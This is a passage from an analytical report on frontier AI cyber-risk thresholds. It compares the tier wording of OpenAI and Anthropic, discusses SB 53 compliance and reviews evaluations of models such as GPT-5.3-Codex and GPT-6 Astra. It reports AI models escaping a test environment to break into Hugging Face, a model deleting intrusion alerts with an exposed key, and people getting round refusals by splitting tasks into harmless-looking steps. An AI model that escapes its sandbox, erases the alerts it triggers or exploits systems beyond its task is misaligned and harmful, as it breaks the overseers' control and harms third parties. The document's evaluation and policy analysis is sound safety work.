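OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons still refer to novices and experts, as its voluntary thresholds do. Cyber Tier 2 is the only case in which OpenAI added an attacker to an existing threshold that named none.

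### One model and three attackers

Suppose that breaking into a well-defended company takes 400 hours of skilled work, and that a new model can do 360 of them. Three attackers obtain the model. (All the numbers are invented.)

- A criminal group of five people has 8,000 working hours a year. Its capacity rises from 20 break-ins a year to 200.
- A criminal syndicate of 150 people has 240,000 hours. Its capacity rises from 600 break-ins to 6,000.
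- A state agency with 2,000 staff wants access to 50 particular networks and can already get into 40 of them. The other ten are not connected to the internet. The model saves the agency a great deal of labour but gets it into no additional networks.

Both criminal groups are short of labour, so an assessor thinking of criminals would probably rate the model High. An assessor thinking of the state agency might see no bottleneck that the model removes. Under Tier 2, the assessor only has to consider the five-person group, whose capacity has grown tenfold. A tenfold increase is surely "substantial", so the model reaches Tier 2.

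The syndicate gains 30 times as many additional break-ins as the small group, but its gain doesn't affect the Tier 2 verdict. Leaving it out does no harm here, because the same model helps both groups. Such overlap is common in practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a method of running automated attacks that the company first documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025. The company has since seen the method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

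The added words matter more when a model helps only some attackers. A model might write ransomware, plan attacks and negotiate with victims in their own language. A group of five may not have people for all of these jobs, whereas the syndicate has a department for each. An assessor who applies High with the syndicate in mind could miss the danger, but Tier 2's wording directs the assessor to the attackers the model helps.

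Conversely, suppose that a model finds valuable zero-days, but each one takes $300,000 of computing and three full-time specialists to sort the real flaws from the false leads. The syndicate and the state agency can afford this, but the five-person group can't. The model might well be High, since it largely automates the discovery of useful flaws. On a literal reading of Tier 2, though, it doesn't qualify, because it doesn't help small organisations. It doesn't fit Tier 1 comfortably either, because Tier 1 refers to known methods of attack.

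It is also unclear what counts as "small". The team in RAND's OC3 class, ten professionals with $1 million, is small by headcount but not by budget. EU law defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet, but OpenAI does not adopt that definition, and it fits criminal groups poorly. Large ransomware operations often rent their software to independent teams, so an assessor could treat the syndicate of 150 as one large organisation or as 30 small ones. A lone hacker is not an organisation, but a model that could do this much for one person would almost certainly also help a team of five.

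The phrase is vague, but it makes Tier 2 easier to test than High because researchers can recruit teams of five. Wages for twenty such teams would total $3 million over two months at $15,000 per person per month, compared with $200 million for the equivalent trial of state-sized teams. OpenAI would still have to specify how skilled the teams should be at the start and how much they must improve.

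### Anthropic's two cyber tiers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic described a tiered system for assessing cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but did not quote the tiers. It summarised the two cyber tiers in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

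The summary doesn't mention any class of attacker, though the full tiers might. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but a large-scale operation still needs human contributions to succeed. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". In hacking, persistence means keeping access to a system after breaking in.

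| Framework and tier | Attacker | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | None | Matches public resources or helps with known methods | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "Small organizations" | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | None | Develops zero-day exploits or carries out novel attacks | Nothing, or only set a general goal |
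| Anthropic, Tier 1 | None in the summary | Helps with known methods | Contribute to large-scale operations |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | None in the summary | Runs whole operations and develops new offensive capabilities | Nothing |

The labour-saving model from the example would be in Anthropic's Tier 1, whichever of the three attackers used it, because each break-in still takes 40 hours of human work. It would be in OpenAI's Tier 2. The two companies could therefore agree completely about a model's abilities but disagree about whether it had crossed an important threshold.

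Anthropic's tiers also seem to leave a gap for a model that can run ordinary ransomware attacks from start to finish without human help. Unlike Tier 1 models, it doesn't depend on people, but it lacks the novelty that Tier 2 requires. The five-person group would find it extremely useful, and a serious enough attack would fall under California's cyber clause, which requires autonomy but not novelty. An assessor would need the full text to determine which tier takes precedence.

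Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 in September 2026, although it was the company's strongest model at hacking so far. Anthropic said that the model was completing more tasks by itself and getting closer to Tier 2, but that the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability". "Novel" probably means more here than finding a new flaw, since Anthropic's partners had already found many new flaws with an earlier Mythos model.

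The system card's four cyber tests provide only part of the evidence needed for this verdict. In one, the model had to turn crashes found in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Two others also began with known flaws. In the fourth, the model looked for flaws in open-source software without hints and tried to exploit them. It found at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7 percent of trials, but took control of a program's execution on only 17 targets, out of roughly 830 entry points.

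These results are impressive for exploit writing, but none of the tests involves staying inside a defended network while its owners try to remove the intruder, which "adaptive persistence" presumably requires. Anthropic must have judged that part of Tier 2 on other grounds, so another assessor with only the four scores could not confirm the verdict.

The tier also did not determine which safeguards the model received. Anthropic says its tiers inform the measures it needs before a broad release, but it added cyber safeguards to the public version, Fable 5.1, while the model was still in the lower tier. The tier assignment applies only to that model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a successor released in November, and the successor's system card is the source to cite for a current tier.

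### Why the legal and voluntary documents differ

The most concrete difference is the amount of harm. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, whereas its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Five criminals are much more likely to cause $1 billion in losses than $300 billion, perhaps by breaking into a supplier that thousands of companies use, so it makes sense to consider small organisations when the threshold is lower.

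OpenAI doesn't explain why it added them. Another likely reason is the Code's reference to barriers to entry, which keep out small groups, among others. OpenAI's general definition of cyber offence follows the Code closely and includes the same phrase.

California's definition fits Tier 2 less well because the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 applies to damage from a single incident, and Tier 2 is about increasing the number of attacks. In the example, the five-person group could carry out 180 more break-ins a year. If each cost its victim $2 million, the additional losses would total $360 million, but every incident would fall far below the threshold.

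For Anthropic, the main difference is that the Code requires signatories to cover cyber offence. Anthropic removed hacking from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but as a signatory it could not leave hacking out of its compliance framework. When Anthropic introduced that framework, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to reflect its view of best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. On cyber, the compliance framework now goes further than the policy, which has no threshold for that risk.

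Liability may also affect the wording. A developer that breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework can face a penalty, so its lawyers have reason to choose flexible wording and promise only what the company is sure to do. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its legal framework, and the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Both could make the framework more stable than a voluntary policy, though not necessarily more precise.

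The similarities are easier to explain, because legislators largely wrote existing industry practice into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found this in comparing state and international rules up to June 2026. OpenAI already had High and Critical thresholds and could reuse most of their text.

### Which document governs

OpenAI states that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices but gives no rule for cases where they conflict. By contrast, Anthropic uses its compliance framework to meet legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

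A company can usually avoid a conflict by following whichever document is stricter. For example, OpenAI might judge the model that finds zero-days only for attackers with plenty of money and staff to be High but not Tier 2. The Preparedness Framework would then require strong safeguards before release, and the legal framework would not prevent OpenAI from applying them. If OpenAI released the model without them, it would break its voluntary promise, but California could not penalise it for that alone, because SB 53 enforces only the legal framework. The state might have a case if OpenAI had also misled the public, since the law separately prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

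The documents also apply at different times. OpenAI's legal framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only where a model might circumvent oversight. The Critical threshold in the voluntary document also applies during development, so that document matters more for a dangerous model that OpenAI has not released.

Even where the legal framework clearly applies, California has limited means of enforcing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state's attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just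 large enough for the main duties to apply.

The vague wording of the tiers would add to the attorney general's difficulties. To show that OpenAI had wrongly kept a model out of Tier 2, the state would have to prove that the model gave "substantial" help to "small" organisations, and OpenAI could argue for a narrow reading of both words. The EU's AI Office may be better placed to challenge a company's classification of a model, because signatories have to give it their full frameworks, not just the published summaries.

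## How OpenAI judged its models High and then Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI began treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity capability, and in September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, but in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and could not rule it out.

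### The three tests for High

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and it reached the same verdict on the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. To decide what a High model would have to do, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. All of these attacks required finding advanced exploits, directing an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each of these three skills and set pass marks to serve as early warnings, which it calls "canary thresholds".

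| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Break into prepared targets to retrieve a hidden text | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Isolated skills and planned routes |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Web applications only |
| Cyber Range | Complete multi-stage attacks on imitation networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | Weaker defences and fewer distractions than a real hardened network |

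GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The text of the system card doesn't state the pass marks, but one can be roughly inferred from the results. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. If that score was the reason, the pass mark was above GPT-5.2-Codex's 87 percent and no higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models were about three attempts apart out of 102, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement on the Cyber Range was much larger.

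The Cyber Range is also scored more generously. The model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if one succeeds. Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario in which it had to get past software that detects intruders. At first it used a key the designers had left exposed by mistake to delete the alerts it had set off, but it failed once they corrected the mistake. This failure matters because detection is a large part of what makes a target hardened.

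Irregular, the outside security lab, found a similar weakness. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate was 86 percent on simulated network attacks and 72 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 53 percent on evading defences. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack under realistic constraints. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" and says the model eases bottlenecks, especially in vulnerability research. OpenAI's threshold refers to a model that *removes* bottlenecks, so on a strict reading Irregular's findings don't show that the model meets it.

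### Why a low score settles more than a high one

OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing even one rules out that rating. A model that passes all three might still not be High, because the tests are easier than real operations.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that assessors give a new model a 30 percent chance of being High before they test it. A High model would pass all three tests 95 percent of the time, and a weaker model 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is High becomes

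P(High | pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.67

If the model fails, the chance that it is High drops to about 2.6 percent. A pass is less conclusive, because there is still a one in three chance that the model isn't High.

A low score is only this informative if the testers brought out the model's full ability. The OpenAI framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since better supporting software may bring out more. GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and Irregular had to restart it.

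OpenAI uses a different rule for biological weapons. Astra scored 41 percent on a test of published laboratory procedures with a pass mark of 54, and would have scored only 45 percent if its refusals had counted as correct answers. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, as a precaution, because it passed the other three tests once refusals counted as successes. Under the cyber rule, one clear failure would have ruled High out, so nobody could have predicted both verdicts from the scores and pass marks alone. There may be a good reason for the difference. The cyber tests represent three separate skills that every severe attack required, whereas the biology tests all measure related kinds of laboratory troubleshooting.

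### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and its framework calls for safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

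OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. (Gallagher takes the Midas Project's side.)

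The text gives OpenAI some support. Its table of thresholds lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, while the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI in effect applied the autonomy condition to the safeguards too, which is a possible reading, since the safeguards exist to deal with the risks.

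Another passage weakens that reading. In a Safeguards Report, its internal case that the protections are adequate, OpenAI can claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. A lack of autonomy therefore seems to be a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would still have to write the report and defend the claim. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its internal monitoring at the time, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate for such a report.

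The two abilities also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it. One way for a model to be High is to automate a cyber operation from end to end, and OpenAI said it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. It is hard to see how the company could be much surer that the model lacked long-range autonomy. (The definition also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, so the overlap isn't complete.)

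OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. So when it was unsure, it assumed that the model had hacking ability but lacked autonomy. The critics have the better case on the wording, but as Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases the model.

### The question raised by the Hugging Face break-in

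The next dispute was about whether a model had reached Critical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin said the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the threshold but saw room for doubt, because the zero-day condition requires exploits "of all severity levels". He thought this might mean that a model had to show it could take control of an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the rest of the machine.

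The novel-attack condition seems to fit the incident better. The models' goal was to do well on a hacking test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face to get the answers. They did it partly with zero-day exploits, which are among OpenAI's examples of novelty. The condition also doesn't require success against "many" systems. An assessor would still have to decide whether the test environment and Hugging Face were hardened targets, because the attack's success doesn't establish that either way.

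OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not mention the unreleased model separately or explain how it had ruled out Critical for either model. If OpenAI had applied its February rule, it would have needed to be confident that neither model had reached the Critical threshold, and the incident gave it little reason to be.

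### The evidence on Astra

The 7 August announcement was mainly about Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it checked.

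On 1 September OpenAI went further and formally announced that Astra met the threshold. Four days earlier it had restarted its largest training run, which it had paused after the break-in. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI believed it had them, and it included its release plans in the same announcement.

OpenAI had by then stopped using the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests because they had become too easy. One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Astra scored 100 percent, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

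Two things weaken the perfect score as evidence. OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of the older flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but remembered a different one and exploited that instead. The test also gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it measures how well a model writes exploits. It reveals little about whether a model can find flaws by itself, which the zero-day condition requires.

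OpenAI dealt with the first problem by building a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test. Those discoveries are closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than the 100 percent result is, even though the test wasn't designed to find them.

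Other tests compared the two models on a wider range of work.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws, all but one of them zero-days, in software like some that OpenAI uses | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
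| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Plan and carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

CyScenarioBench shows how quickly the models had improved. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on it.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests in which OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on real products. They gave it source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of a task. In one assessment, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened browser and, after 29 hours, combined them into an attack that reached the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

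In the other assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours had turned one into a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the machine, so the exploit alone would not be enough to break in from outside. Still, it is the kind of kernel-level result Johnston had thought the threshold might require.

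The experts could not contribute ideas, but they noticed that the browser was the wrong version and set a new task. This seems closer to changing the goal than to helping with the work, and Astra would presumably have started with the official version if the experts had supplied it. A strict assessor might still call the change human intervention.

### From two products to "many" systems

The zero-day condition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI published detailed expert results for only two products. The company bases its judgment on the tests "all together", and doesn't explain how it weighed them or how many systems would have been enough.

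Statistics alone can't close that gap. OpenAI didn't choose the browser and the operating system at random, but even if it had, two successes in two attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 16 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval. The best argument for OpenAI's verdict is probably that it picked products it regarded as hardened. Large companies spend heavily on defending popular browsers and operating systems, so a model that can break both should be able to break a good deal of less carefully defended software.

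Irregular's results partly support that argument. Astra found zero-days in a broad range of products (browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases). One flaw would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Astra solved only 38 percent of the FrontierCyber challenges and none of the seven in the hardest group, and it did not succeed against any target that Irregular considered fully hardened. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results.

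The word "critical" requires another inference. When it planned Astra's safeguards, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. None of the published results describes an attack on a power station's controls or a bank's network. The browser and operating-system results are most relevant to the first scenario. They matter for the other two only if power stations and banks run the same software. Many do, usually with further defences around it.

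An assessor who counts products might therefore find that Astra had beaten only a few and not call it Critical. An assessor who counts the machines running those products would reach "many" with the browser alone. OpenAI's verdict is reasonable, especially given the expert results, but the threshold's wording doesn't require it.

### Which condition Astra met

Meeting either of two conditions is enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI quotes both in its announcement and in the system card's cyber assessment, but doesn't specify in either place which one Astra met.

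OpenAI's summaries of the threshold point to the zero-day condition. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, repeats the announcement's looser summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, uses nearly the same words. Both describe finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but not carrying out a whole attack.

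The published evidence that Astra meets the novel-attack condition is weaker. It solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. In Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra succeeded in every attempt at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but in only 52 percent of attempts at evading defences. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53 percent on evasion in February, though Irregular may have changed the exercises since then. A model that is still often caught may be unable to finish an attack on a company whose staff are watching the network, however good its exploits are.

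The omission makes the verdict harder to check. If OpenAI relied only on the zero-day condition, rejecting its reading of "many" is enough to refute the verdict. If it relied on both conditions, a critic would also have to argue about what counts as a "novel" strategy. The omission matters less for safeguards, because OpenAI designed them to stop both exploit development and complete attacks.

OpenAI does consider attackers when it plans those safeguards. For each catastrophic scenario, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, and it assesses "well-resourced actors and smaller operations". In February it had also written profiles of possible attackers, which it did not publish, and had classed phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as ordinary abuse rather than severe risk. An outsider who wants to check the capability rating therefore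 has no defined attacker to test against.

### How much doubt is enough

The case for treating a model as High before anyone has proved that it is depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is High, L the added harm to expect if OpenAI releases a High model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having when

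p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose C is $100 million and L is $5 billion. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance that the model is High exceeds 2 percent. These figures are invented, but even a small chance of harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe would make L large. Waiting for proof would be a poor policy, especially since proof could take months of trials and OpenAI releases new models every few weeks or months.

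A company that must take precautions when in doubt also has less to gain by arguing that the evidence falls just short of a threshold. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky's remark that Anthropic's old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. The benefit of precaution disappears if the company can decide afterwards which obligations apply to a model it merely "treats as" High, as OpenAI did with the misalignment safeguards.

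The rule's weakness is that OpenAI hasn't specified how much doubt it will tolerate. Two assessors might both put the chance that a model is High at 5 percent and still disagree about whether they had ruled it out. With the invented figures above, even the model that failed its tests had a 2.6 percent chance of being High, which is enough to justify safeguards. OpenAI must use a less demanding standard, since it released GPT-5.2-Codex as a model below High, but it hasn't published a figure.

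The February decision also didn't establish where High begins. In practice, OpenAI treated a model as High if it passed the three canary tests, two of which OpenAI has since retired. The official definition of High remains, but no one has publicly identified a result that would confirm that a model meets it. When a later system card describes a model as High, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI believes the model has the abilities in that definition or only that it might.

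At Critical, too, Astra went from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September without passing any published score or number of targets. The text of the card gives no pass marks for the Critical cyber tests, though OpenAI publishes provisional ones for biological weapons, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits that setting those marks was difficult.

OpenAI could keep the precaution and still define the threshold by publishing two cutoffs. A model that passed the lower one would get the safeguards immediately, and passing the higher one would confirm the rating. For Critical, outside experts might choose ten hardened products in advance, and the rating would be confirmed if a model produced working zero-day exploits for at least five of them within fixed limits on time and computing. Five is arbitrary, but "many" also requires someone to choose a number, and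 OpenAI currently does so after seeing the results. The framework revision that Axios reported in August would be an obvious place to publish both cutoffs.

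## Evidence on which attackers gain from AI

OpenAI judged Astra by what the model could do by itself, which suits a threshold that names no attacker. If a threshold names an attacker, assessors also need to know what that kind of attacker can do with and without the model. Direct evidence of this is scarce because few researchers have run controlled trials of hacking, and the main recent ones involve novices and other non-experts. For stronger attackers, assessors have to rely on tests of the model alone, records of misuse and expert estimates.

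### Trials with and without a model

In an early experiment for DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), people with varying hacking experience played cyber war games in June 2023 using either ChatGPT or search engines.

RAND ran a much more recent trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical people attempted three simulated attacks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Only half of them could use AI models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

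Nearly all participants failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' rate by 5. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Both results suggest that novices gain more from AI, but the estimated gains were generally not statistically significant.

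The trial was probably too small to detect even a fairly large gain. Suppose hypothetically that half the participants were novices, and that 20 percent of them succeeded without AI and 38 percent with it. With 39 novices in each group, the 95 percent interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. RAND would have needed about 96 novices in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 18-point gain. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

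Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. The models' safeguards also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those had to follow up at least three times, so an attacker using a model without safeguards might gain more.

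RAND later tested Claude Code, which solved every challenge. The human participants had chatbots and eight hours. The agent needed only simple prompts that required no meaningful security knowledge, and occasional help when a process stopped responding. RAND concludes that anyone able to install the agent could now complete the challenges. If an agent does all the work, people with the least skill gain the most. But RAND did not give the agent to a new group of novices, and nobody was defending the targets.

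*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, reports a smaller trial about "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run programs that other people wrote. In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. The researchers divided each task into harmless-looking steps, which rarely triggered refusals.

Novices with the code progressed 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent interval, 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis compared results task by task and estimated a 59 percent chance that an assisted novice would outperform an unassisted one. Its interval of 46 to 72 percent included 50 percent, which would mean no benefit. The trial provides some evidence that models help novices, though getting a step further does not mean completing an attack.

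Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers closed 47 percent of the gap to the best ones. Some of this improvement could be due to chance. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without the code, some would have ranked low because of bad luck and improved on a second attempt anyway.

By contrast, in a November 2025 hacking contest, experienced teams gained a good deal from AI while less-skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an analysis of 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without, which had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges.

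Hack The Box, which ran the contest, didn't randomly assign teams to use AI, though it calls the contest a controlled comparison. Strong teams that chose AI may have differed from strong teams that didn't, for example by having better programmers. The analysis also left out teams that attempted no challenges, and these could include beginners who never got their agent working. The contest therefore gives reason to doubt that novices always gain most, but it can't establish the opposite.

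### Testing an "amateur" threshold

A trial could test a threshold worded like Google's 2024 one about amateurs. In a hypothetical example, researchers would recruit 200 people who match RAND's OC1 class and give them five days to try to shut down a replica of a hospital network while staff watch for intruders. The researchers would randomly assign 100 people to use the model with its refusals removed and give the other 100 a search engine and free hacking tools.

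The researchers also decide in advance that the model crosses the threshold if the whole 95 percent interval for the gain in success rate is above 10 percentage points.

Five people succeed without the model and 25 succeed with it. The gain is 20 points, and its standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 20, from about 10.5 to 29.5 points, so the model narrowly crosses the threshold.

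Now suppose that the control group could also use an open-weight model, and that 18 of them succeeded. The gain falls to 7 points, with an interval from about −4 to 18, and the model doesn't cross the threshold. This baseline is realistic, because AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 hacking tasks as the most capable models released four months earlier. The original comparison measures how much an amateur gains from AI, while the new one measures how much this model adds to AI that anyone can download, so a threshold has to specify which gain counts.

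It also has to specify how much uplift is enough. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, covers a model that gives "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, compared with other publicly available research and tools. Amazon says trials can measure uplift, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the company doesn't define how much is material. With the invented results above, assessors might disagree about whether 20 points is enough or 30 is needed.

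Even a good trial may be out of date by the time it is published. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would more than triple in the eight months between the start of RAND's trial and its publication. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running such trials. The solutions they describe include standard libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions, which should make it easier to repeat a trial with a newer model.

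### Tests graded by human skill

Tests without human participants are much quicker to run. AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically require more than ten. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of the apprentice tasks.

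No model completed an expert task until April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI results for the expert level:

| Model | Average pass rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
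| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap between the two figures for Mythos Preview is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two models means little.

The tests are also becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower set. AISI has since built harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards disabled, solved the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

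A model's success on expert tasks doesn't show that it can turn any user into an expert, because the testers do much that a novice would have to do alone. They choose the target, make sure it has a weakness, give the model a clear goal, connect its tools and pay for the computing. AISI's expert tests allow up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a real attacker faces more ambiguous conditions than a model that has been told exactly what to retrieve.

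A novice may also be unable to tell when the model is wrong. Suppose that a model reports ten ways into a company's network, three of which are real. An expert might identify the three before touching the network, while a novice might try all ten and alert the company on the first attempt. A test that gives credit for any successful attempt may not penalize the model for the false reports.

Safeguards can widen the gap between novices and experts. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to bypass one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It has often found protections outside biology much easier to bypass, so those against hacking may be weaker.

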